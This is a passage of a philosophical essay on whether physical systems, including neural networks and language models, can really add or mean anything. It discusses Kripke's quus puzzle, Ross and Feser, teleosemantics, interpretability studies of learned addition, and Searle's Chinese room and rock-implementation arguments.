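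Lewis's approach may even explain why Anna differs from the machine with eight wheels. The function that starts again at 100,000,000 is fairly natural (a car's odometer and a clock work this way), and it fits the machine's behaviour perfectly. So by Lewis's standard the machine may not compute unrestricted addition. Anna's other habits favour unrestricted addition in her case. For example, when she runs out of paper, she fetches another sheet instead of concluding that the sum is zero.

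### What a state is for

The broken calculator raised the problem of malfunction, which neither reply so far explains satisfactorily. Teleosemantics tries to explain it using biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. According to teleosemantics, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and functions come from natural selection or learning. That history would determine the functions of a brain's states, as users determine the functions of the drinks machine's states.

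The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with the idea that a state carries information about whatever it reliably occurs with. This idea alone can't explain error. If a frog's brain responds to both flies and pellets, the response reliably occurs with flies-or-pellets, so it is never wrong. He therefore added that a state represents something only if it has acquired the function of indicating it, for example because an animal learned to use the state to guide its movements. A state can then misrepresent something by failing to perform its function.

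Dretske saw that it isn't always clear what something's function is. Some bacteria in northern waters contain tiny magnets, which steer them along the earth's magnetic field. There the field slopes downward, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held over the water can draw them up to the surface, where they die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, but if their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have worked perfectly.

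Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, tried to answer this by looking at what uses the signal. The parts that move the bacterium have historically kept it alive only when it swam toward less oxygen, so on her account the signal represents the direction of less oxygen, and the bar magnet causes a mistake. Feser quotes a harder case from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. A dog is just as happy with fresh meat, canned meat or vegetable protein that tastes like meat. Putnam says that evolution designed the dog's ideas to be successful, not true, so nothing makes its idea an idea of meat in particular. Millikan can reply that the dog's ancestors ate meat and not vegetable protein. But they also ate food with a certain taste that nourished them, and it isn't obvious which description gives the content of the dog's idea.

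Millikan responded to Kripke in 1990 with the example of hoverflies. A male hoverfly that sees a female turns to intercept her, at an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. We can invent a "quus"-like rule that prescribes the same turns in all the cases hoverflies have met so far. Millikan says this isn't the hoverfly's rule, because his ancestors did not catch females *by* following it. If he makes a wrong turn today, he has broken the ordinary rule, whatever his present dispositions are.

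This explains error better than dispositions alone can. But every past success fits both rules, so Millikan has to say that one rule explains the successes while the other only matches them. That is reasonable, and people in every science talk this way. But it relies on something like Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties, because selection by itself cannot favour addition over a function that differs only for numbers nobody has ever encountered.

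### No fact, or no way to know it

Peter Dillard's *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) raises two objections to Ross. As Feser reports them, the first is that Ross shows at most that we cannot tell from the physical evidence which function someone is computing. The second is that a philosopher could give up the claim that thought is determinate.

Feser answers the charge about evidence by pointing out that Kripke meant his argument to be about facts. Kripke said that even an omniscient God could find nothing in Kripke's past that settled whether he meant plus or quus. But quoting Kripke shows only what he was trying to prove, not that he proved it. Scholars still dispute how his argument works. Hannah Ginsborg thinks it depends on an argument about knowledge, while *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* defends the usual view that Kripke's questions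 about knowledge are only a way to present an argument about facts.

Dillard (2014), in *Ross revisited*, added a biological example. In mitosis, a cell divides into two cells with the same chromosomes. "Schmitosis" does the same for an enormous number of divisions and then produces different chromosomes. Every observed division fits both descriptions, but nobody concludes that cells don't really undergo mitosis or that mitosis is immaterial.

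Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that Dillard has confused indeterminacy with irreducibility. An Aristotelian can say that mitosis is physical and still more than the sum of lower-level facts. According to Feser, mitosis differs because Ross's argument is about meaning, which mitosis does not have.

That reply causes trouble for Ross. His second step says that *no* physical process has one exact form, and he applies it to falling bodies, which also have no meaning. If the step covers processes without meaning, Dillard's example is a fair test, and it seems to show that such a process can be of one kind rather than another even when no finite series of observations proves which. If the step covers only meaning, Ross can't derive it from general facts about physical processes. He would have to show that nothing physical could make a symbol mean addition,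 which Lewis and Millikan deny.

Feser also has the better argument in another exchange. Dillard had argued that computation can be determinate because circuits that compute "and" and "or" are physically different. Feser replies that whether a circuit is an "and" gate or a broken gate of some other kind depends on the designer. Even a working circuit can be ambiguous. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the circuit computes "and". But if high stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "or". Feser (2016), in *Aristotle, Searle, and computation in Nova et Vetera (UPDATED)*, connects this with John Searle's view that computation depends on an observer. The example shows that a single component does not determine its own interpretation, but it leaves open whether the component's place in a larger system, or its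 history, could supply one.

### Does Ross show that thought is determinate?

Dillard suggests that a naturalist could give up the claim that thought has one exact form and still talk about validity, because whether a formula follows from others in a formal language is a fact about the language, not about anyone's thinking. Feser answers that even if such facts hold, someone whose thoughts have no definite form cannot be following them. Both points are compatible with Husserl's separation of logic from psychology.

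Dillard also borrowed an idea from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that we can count someone as meaning what we mean if her remarks don't strike us as bizarre. But whether an argument seems bizarre is a poor test of whether it is valid. Feser's example is the argument that either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue, 2 + 2 is not 5, and therefore the sky is blue. Students find this valid argument very odd, while many people nod along to invalid ones. Their nods would also need interpreting, just as Anna's words do.

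So Ross is right that people sometimes add and sometimes reason validly, and that a theory which denies this has a serious problem. But his argument also requires the exact form to be complete within a single act of thinking. Ross's defenders say that when Anna adds 11 and 11, the thought itself rules out skaddition. They agree that her answer, her words and the pictures in her mind are all as ambiguous as a calculator's display, so none of these can rule it out.

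Kripke considered this view, that meaning addition is a basic state that nobody can explain in other terms, and called it "desperate". He found it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many cases. Feser replies that Kripke assumes without argument that meaning must reduce to something else. He also draws on an older distinction between two kinds of sign. Smoke and printed words exist as physical things apart from what they signify, so we can ask what makes them signify it. A concept is a "formal sign", which has no nature apart from what it is about, and there is no further question of how it got its content. Feser argues that some signs must be of this kind, because otherwise every sign would need another sign to interpret it, without end.

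The regress shows that interpretation has to stop somewhere. Wittgenstein thought it stops in practice, when people with a certain training simply go on in the same way. Feser thinks it stops in a thought that needs no interpretation. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the thought is immaterial. A materialist could say that certain brain states have their content as a basic fact, and this would be just as mysterious as Feser's view.

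The physicist Robert Oerter objected that if Ross's argument shows that a machine cannot add, it also shows that a woman called Hilda cannot add. Feser answers that this follows only if Hilda is wholly physical, which is the point in dispute. He is logically correct, but Oerter's example raises a fair question about evidence. Hilda and a calculator may leave identical records of sums, so someone who credits only Hilda with addition must be relying on something else. If it is her explanations, her corrections of her own mistakes and her ability to use sums in new situations, a materialist can count these as evidence too.

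Brian Leftow, an American philosopher of religion, suggested that the missing facts might lie outside the brain, in the thinker's surroundings. Feser replies that we can treat the brain and the whole universe as one big machine and ask again whether its next answer will be correct or a malfunction. This reply would work if the universe contained only a sequence of events, but it is much less persuasive if the universe also contains dispositions, natural likenesses and functions with a history, which are what the materialist wants to use.

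Ross therefore shows that people mean addition, if we are willing to argue about the matter. But he assumes that Anna would still mean it in a single act considered apart from her training, her other habits and her history. Without that assumption, human thought and physical processes may have the same kind of determinacy, which comes from many facts together and is enough to rule out quus.

### If no machine can add

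If Ross is right, even a computer that proved theorems beyond any mathematician's reach would only be simulating proof, because more speed, more memory and fewer errors would not give its processes one exact form. No achievement by a machine could count against Ross's view, and the same is true of Spaemann's.

Ross's comparisons make this sound more damaging than it is. A calculator gives an accountant the total, whereas a flight simulator doesn't take a pilot anywhere. Ross would say that the machine handles only signals, which the accountant interprets as numbers. Even so, a bridge designed with this "simulated" arithmetic will stand up as well as any other.

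The argument also assumes that machines are wholly physical. Both sides usually agree, so Ross and Feser don't have to defend this. But they hold that a human body, though made of ordinary matter, belongs to a being that also does something immaterial. The quus example doesn't explain why this would be true of people and not of computers. Feser's reason is that a computer is an artefact whose makers impose its functions, whereas a living thing has functions of its own. Spaemann also held this Aristotelian view, which needs a separate defence.

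If Ross is wrong about physical processes, some machines may add, but not necessarily every calculator. Whether a machine adds would depend on how it gets its results, what it does when it runs out of room for digits, and whether anything in its history or other behaviour makes a particular result a mistake. An engineer can work out much of this for a machine with gears from its drawings, but nobody has drawings of the procedure used by a network that has learned from examples.

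## A neural network that learns to add

Researchers can sometimes use a trained network's weights and activations to work out the procedure it follows, and then test their explanation by altering the network. Addition is one of the tasks for which they understand this procedure best.

### Addition on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the inner workings of a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They had trained it to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network received each number as a label without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for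 testing.

The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the pairs left out of training. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and his colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on circles. On one circle, each number lies 14/113 of a turn beyond the number before it. So 50 lies 700/113 of a turn from the start, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another. Likewise, 80 ends up at 103/113. Adding the two rotations gives 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113 of another, which is where 17 lies.

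The network stores the coordinates of each point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them by a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 50 and 80, this gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by how close that answer's point on the circle is to the result, with 1 as the highest score.

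One circle would not be enough to separate 17 from 25, because eight steps of 14/113 come to almost a full turn, which puts 25 right next to 17 with a score of 0.998. The network uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113. On the second circle, 25 lies nearly opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 about 1.4. These five step sizes are not special. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), different step sizes compete within each neuron during training, and the network's random starting values largely determine which one dominates.

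A pattern inside a network may have nothing to do with its answers, so the researchers also tested whether changing the pattern changed the answers. Removing any one of the five step sizes from the network's output clearly increased its errors, while removing everything else reduced them. Replacing the real activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with values from a trigonometric formula did not change accuracy. When the researchers deleted the part of the activity that carried the five circles, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

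They could also follow the circles as they formed. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes and built the circles over the next 8,000, while its answers to unseen pairs remained poor. Those answers improved sharply when training removed what was left of the memorised ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in simpler networks trained on data with many wrong answers. Some of these networks were right only 0.40 percent of the time, but the researchers used patterns in their weights to build an idealised adder that was right 95.8 percent of the time. Some of that improvement came from the researchers tidying up the patterns, but the result still shows that a network's answers can be a poor guide to what it contains.

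### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized large language models, which were not trained only to add, sum numbers from 0 to 99. They again found numbers arranged in circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, and also along a line in increasing order. The circle with a period of 10, for example, tracks the last digit.

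To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran a model on one sum, then on another with a different first number. During the second run, they replaced the internal state for that number with a reconstruction of the state from the first run, made only from the circles and the line. This pushed the model toward the answer to the first sum almost as strongly as copying the whole state did. The errors of GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, are also consistent with this structure. More than 70 percent of the wrong numbers it gave were off by exactly 10, and a shift of 10 doesn't change a number's position on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

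Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models add by rotation, as the smaller network does, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Other researchers have found small networks that do modular addition on circles by a different method, nicknamed "Pizza" (the rotation method is "Clock"). The evidence that the models use circles is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by rotation.

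*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a different-looking method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits and relies on what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

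When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace showed the same two paths as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, the second by imitating explanations in its training text. Their tracing relies on a simplified substitute for the model, and they say it gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they checked the last-digit path in the real model. That path is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal began, 1959. When they replaced the component for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

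Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the same mechanism behind questions that do not look like sums. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it arranges the months in a circle and could have moved six places round. When the researchers copied the relevant state from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually answered 14 (or, oddly, 114). A group of 28 neurons does this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

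Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to an algorithm. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), some find that large models have only a collection of rules of thumb, each working for a limited range of numbers. Haiku's rough estimate of the sum seems to be of this kind. The paper also reports its own experiment, in which a small network trained on multiplication developed an explicit record of the carry. It suggests that large models lack such a record because their training data never required one.

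### When a state is a representation

Researchers say these circles represent numbers. In the weakest sense of "represent", a state represents anything it carries information about. *Use and usability* (2026) notes that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree doesn't use that information.

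*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses stricter criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, which require information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Adding the test that the experimenters rely on gives four conditions:

1. The state carries information about something.
2. The system uses this information to do a task.
3. Changing the state changes the system's behaviour in the way that the supposed content predicts.
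4. The state can misrepresent.

The circles in the network that adds modulo 113 meet the first two conditions. The evidence for the third is weaker, because most of the experiments removed circles or replaced activity with an equivalent formula. Removing a part can show that it matters without showing what it is about. Pulling out the power cable, for example, would also stop the network from adding. Feucht and colleagues ran a better test on a model that can add months. When asked what comes four months after March, the model computes 4 + 3 = 7, which corresponds to July. They changed the state from 7 to 6, expecting the model to answer June, and such changes generally shifted the answers as predicted. The model's circle of months carries information about the order of the months, but the model does not seem to use it to add. The change from 1995 to 1998 in Haiku's citation is evidence of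 the same kind as the change from 7 to 6.

Misrepresentation is the hardest condition to meet. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations, which can be false, from information, which is always true. The best example comes from *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate each carry before writing the columns that produce it. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the columns to the right of the hundreds are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, and the carry into the hundreds is 1.

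Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal state varies smoothly with this quantity. The model makes the most errors when the quantity is close to a whole number, such as 0.98 or 1.02, and the digit is then usually wrong by one. Pushing the state toward a higher carry made the model write the next digit up, and a smaller push was enough when the state was already near the boundary. If the true carry is 0 but the model is in the state that normally goes with a carry of 1, the state seems to misrepresent the carry.

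A critic could object that the state correctly indicates a value close to 1, and that only people call this a wrong carry. The frog that snaps at pellets raises the same problem, and the same answer is available. Training shaped the state because it helped the model write the right digit, which requires the correct carry, so its function is to indicate the carry. This answer is reasonable, but the training data came from people, so a defender of original intentionality can say that the function also comes from people, as with the drinks machine.

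*Representation in large language models* rejects the fourth condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure on their own, so a test for representations need not mention error. That may be right for researchers who want to predict what a model will do, but a test that leaves out error cannot distinguish a representation from something like smoke, which indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it.

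### Does the mechanism rule out quus?

The network that adds modulo 113 is a useful test of Ross's claim that no physical process is a case of plus rather than quus. Researchers can run all 12,769 pairs of inputs, which leaves no untested pair on which a rival function could give a different answer.

Early in training, the network already gives the right answers on the roughly 3,800 training pairs, but only because it has stored them. The finished network gives the same answers by rotating points. An enormous number of functions fit those answers, yet someone who had seen only the training pairs could examine the weights and predict which network would do well on the rest. The mechanism therefore provides information that the list of answers doesn't. Researchers could also search the weights for the extra step that a rule like quus would need.

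*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this point by proving that two networks can behave so similarly that no number of experiments on inputs and outputs will tell them apart, even though recording a single internal unit will. It also shows that experiments on a network's parts can establish some claims about its mechanism to any chosen level of confidence. In one example, ten training runs of the same language model produced networks with about the same accuracy on a task, but some relied on one component for it and others on two or more.

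Training also favoured rotation for a physical reason. Nanda and colleagues penalised large weights, and storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using the circles. Without this penalty or something similar, their networks never made the late jump. This resembles Lewis's idea that more natural functions are better candidates for what someone means, except that here engineers can measure how simple a function is. That measure depends on the network's design, since a function that needs only small weights in one design may need large ones in another.

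The sceptic can answer that the choice between plus and quus returns when we describe the mechanism. To say that a network rotates points, researchers have to match its activations with angles. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as we like, and that would include an algorithm for quus. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matchings, which read off a quantity by multiplying activations by fixed numbers and adding the results. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists think even linear matchings allow too much, while others think they may exclude too much.

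The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. With a large enough table, someone could match the shapes of passing clouds with the answers to sums, but the table would be doing the adding. We can reasonably require a matching that does little of the adding itself. The sceptic is right that this requirement comes from us and not from the network, but it is no more suspect than preferring "green" to "grue".

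Even a simple description leaves open what the labels stand for. Suppose a clock has four positions, labelled 0, 1, 2 and 3. Starting from 0, moving 1 place and then 2 places leads to 3, so the clock adds. If the same positions are relabelled 1, 2, 4 and 3, the same movement combines 2 and 4 to give 3. This is multiplication modulo 5, since 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found this method in a network trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found the network's workings messy because they analysed it in terms suited to addition. Relabelling the numbers in the right way showed that it multiplied by adding positions on a clock.

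So if we accept the ordinary scientific preference for simple descriptions, we can rule out quus when we know the mechanism. We cannot tell from the mechanism alone that a network is adding numbers rather than multiplying them, or that its labels stand for numbers at all. To settle that, we need facts outside the mechanism, such as how people use the labels or how the network was trained. Ross was therefore right that the internal process leaves something open, but it leaves much less open than he thought.

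### Long numbers and limited precision

Unlike the function plus, every network has limits. On a circle with 113 positions, neighbouring numbers are about three degrees apart. On a circle with a million positions, the scores of the right answer and its neighbour would differ only in the eleventh decimal place, too small a difference for the arithmetic language models normally use. A straight line has a similar problem. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using their positions on the line that best fitted GPT-J's internal states, they got fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80 percent.

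Using several coarse circles avoids much of this difficulty, just as writing a number with several digits does. Low precision also doesn't always prevent a network from learning to add. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found that networks whose weights could take only two or three values still learned modular addition by a similar method.

Language models still fail on long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from getting a carry wrong when a column added up to 9 or 10. The carrying errors looked independent of one another. If a model gets one such carry in a hundred wrong, then in a sum with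 fifty of them it will get all fifty right about 60 percent of the time.

These errors are more like those of a tired clerk than the systematic errors we would expect from a machine that follows quus. But *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) argues that models have not learned the rule for addition. It points out that a model's accuracy often collapses on numbers longer than those it was trained on, whereas someone who had the rule should get worse only gradually.

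In one test they gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of five-digit sums right but only 39 percent of 35-digit sums. Independent errors at a constant rate per digit would have lowered its score to about 48 percent, so they could account for most of the decline. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 percent to zero, whereas such errors alone would have left it at about 25 percent. A more serious problem for the comparison with a clerk is that Qwen wrote every step correctly for only 24 of its 90 right answers to the five-digit sums. Like Haiku, it often reached the right answer without following the written method.

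The models' behaviour with tools is better evidence that they are adding. Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run programs. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result. Using a program when a sum is too long is like Anna's habit of fetching another sheet of paper. Engineers may have trained the model to do this, though, as teachers trained Anna.

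## The Chinese room and the need for a conscious or living subject

A network can follow a procedure for addition, and may even misrepresent a carry, without understanding anything. John Searle argued that running a program would never be enough for a computer to understand, however well it performed.

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) takes its example from Roger Schank's research group at Yale, whose program answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers that he did not. This isn't in the story, but the programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants.

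Searle imagines doing the program's job himself, in Chinese, which he cannot read. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to hand back in response to which others. The rules identify the symbols only by shape. The people outside call the batches a story, questions about it and background information, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, equally well. He understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones, but the people outside cannot tell this from his answers. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

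Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to using programs to model thinking, as meteorologists use them to model the weather.

### Syntax and contents

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are syntactic. They specify operations on symbols by the symbols' form, whatever the symbols mean.
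2. Minds have contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes contents nor suffices for them.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The room is meant to support the premise about syntax, though Searle also calls that premise a logical truth. In another example, he gets bored with the Chinese symbols and decides to read them as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing about the shuffling makes it Chinese conversation rather than chess. He exaggerates how easy this would be, since a reading that turned every possible conversation into a sensible game would have to supply most of the game's structure itself. But some systems do have simple rival readings, such as the clock that adds under one set of labels and multiplies under another. The premise is plausible if it means that form alone does not determine what symbols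 are about.

Searle's conclusion is about programs, but running a program is a physical process. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A recipe on paper isn't crumbly, but the physical process of baking can produce something that is. Searle could answer that a cake is crumbly because of its flour and fat, which the recipe specifies, whereas a program leaves the choice of material open. He says that symbols, as symbols, can only bring about the program's next step. The remaining dispute is whether a physical process can have contents because of how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of.

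### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, who still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

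That inference is invalid, because a whole can lack an ability that one of its parts has. A laptop can run an emulator of an old games console, and the emulator can execute console code that the laptop's own processor cannot. The man's ignorance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he would have so much arithmetic to do that he would be badly placed to notice whether anything understood the conversation. A language model with eight billion weights performs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need about five hundred years per token.

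Still, Searle is right that defenders of the systems reply give no reason to credit the system with understanding except that its answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. He also complains that if input, output and a program in between were sufficient for understanding, a stomach might understand something too. Neither the thought experiment nor the systems reply settles whether the whole system understands.

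Other critics propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving arms. In response, Searle imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about what they mean. He adds that the critics' reply abandons strong AI, since it requires a program to have causal connections with the world. He is right, but someone can give up strong AI and still defend machine understanding. What the man inside knows is again poor evidence about what the robot understands. If reference depends partly on causes outside the thinker, as externalists believe, the camera could help determine what the symbols refer to without the man noticing. It would take a further argument to show that the robot understood them.

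The brain-simulator reply is the most awkward for Searle. In it, the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she follows a story. Searle replaces the computer with a man who follows the program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that the man and the pipes don't understand Chinese, separately or together, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the neurons' power to produce understanding.

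But a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. The pipes lack understanding if it is like rain, but they may have it if it is more like chess. Searle assumes in his examples that it is like rain. He is entitled to that hypothesis, but the pipe example doesn't independently test it, because most people have no idea what to expect of several hundred trillion valves.

In 1990 Searle extended his argument to neural networks. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers, each doing the work of one unit in a network. One man working alone could do any calculation they do together, one step at a time. If the original argument works, it also works against language models, even though nobody wrote their rules by hand.

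### Meaning as a product of the brain

Searle's conclusion sounds like Spaemann's or Ross's, but he started from nearly opposite premises. He held that a machine could obviously think, because "we are precisely such machines." In his view, the brain produces intentionality much as other organs produce milk, and intentionality probably depends just as much on the particular biochemistry that produces it. He argued that strong AI rests on a hidden dualism, because it implies that a mind could in principle run on anything.

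Searle concludes that an artificial thinker would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares this with an electric engine, which works differently from a petrol engine but can drive a car as fast if it has at least as much power. He leaves open whether silicon could have the required powers, and denies only that running a program would be enough by itself, whatever the hardware.

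If the brain produces thoughts as other organs produce milk, it produces the event of judging a theorem true, not the theorem itself, which two people can share. Searle says little about how brains do this. His clearest example is thirst, some kinds of which arise when angiotensin II makes certain cells in the hypothalamus fire. This explains what causes thirst, but not what makes it a desire for water. A critic of strong AI who asks what makes a program's states about hamburgers has to face the same question about neurons, and appealing to "their causal powers" doesn't explain what those powers are. Searle thought we could be sure that brains have such powers because we understand things and we do so with our brains. For a materialist that is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out that the power in question is organisation.

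### Does a rock run every program?

Searle later decided that he had conceded too much in 1980 by assuming that computers at least manipulate symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that even this depends on an observer, because syntax is not a physical property like mass. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. Similarly, we might find an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who use it that way. He also claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program.

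Putnam had offered a proof of something similar in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) goes through in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The example compares a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. We can call the range of conditions it passes through in the first minute s1, in the second s2, and so on up to s7. If we then define state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and state *b* as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through *abababa* in those seven minutes, just as the machine goes through ABABABA. The same trick works for any finite-state machine that takes no input.

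If this were enough for running a program, and running the right program were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* adds that your brain would be running infinitely many programs at once, so you would have every possible mind.

Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if its states *cause* one another in the way the program requires, and only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it never entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms up degree by degree in the morning sun. If we label alternate degrees 0 and 1, the rock seems to act like a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output connected to its input. But the sun causes the changes, and in the evening a rock at the same temperature would cool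 down instead.

These conditions don't exclude everything they should. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it, still counts as running every program that takes no input. If the object also keeps a complete record of its inputs, it counts as running every program whose inputs and outputs match its own. For example, a device that always displays 0 would count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then displays 0 regardless of the result.

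Chalmers therefore adds a condition. Most programs have states made up of many components, such as the separate entries in a memory. Each component has to correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions have to affect one another as the program specifies. An object could satisfy this condition without really running the program only if each region recorded the state of all the others at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers admits that such an object is logically possible and that a perfect definition would exclude it, but no real rock or wall will meet the condition.

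Searle had partly expected this, and granted in his lecture that a tighter definition of computation would probably deal with the wall example. But he thought the deeper problem would remain, and Preston treats the two points as separate arguments. On the deeper point, each side is partly right. We choose which voltage to call 1, and that choice can determine whether a gate counts as an "and" gate or an "or" gate. But relabelling the voltages doesn't change which states cause which, and Chalmers thinks minds depend on that causal pattern. The pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it, but it remains open what the pattern is *about*, which is all Searle needs for his original argument.

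Bishop answers Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given run of a program. The rock and the computer then differ only in what they would have done in other circumstances. Whether that difference could matter to consciousness is a hard question. The American philosopher Tim Maudlin had asked whether blocking a connection that was never going to be used could take away somebody's experience. The corresponding question about meaning is easier, because what Anna means by "plus" plausibly does depend on how she would have answered sums that nobody gave her.

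### Meaning and experience

Husserl described a case close to the Chinese room. Someone admires decorative squiggles and suddenly realises that the squiggles are writing. The marks look the same, but the person now experiences them as signs. Husserl held that this change is in the experience itself, and that a mark has meaning for someone because of a conscious act of taking it to mean something.

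Philosophers who defend phenomenal intentionality hold that the basic kind of aboutness comes from conscious experience, and that all other kinds depend on it. Galen Strawson, a British philosopher, imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but Jacques has an experience of understanding that Jack lacks. The most natural description of Searle handling Chinese is that he lacks this experience too.

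Uwe Meixner, a German philosopher who defends Husserl's account, goes further. In "Classical Intentionality" (2006) he argues that modern theories, including Searle's and Dennett's, leave out what Husserl described, and that intentionality of Husserl's kind cannot be physical. He concludes that dualism is true. But someone can agree that meaning requires consciousness and still think, as Searle did, that consciousness is a biological process, so dualism needs a separate argument about consciousness.

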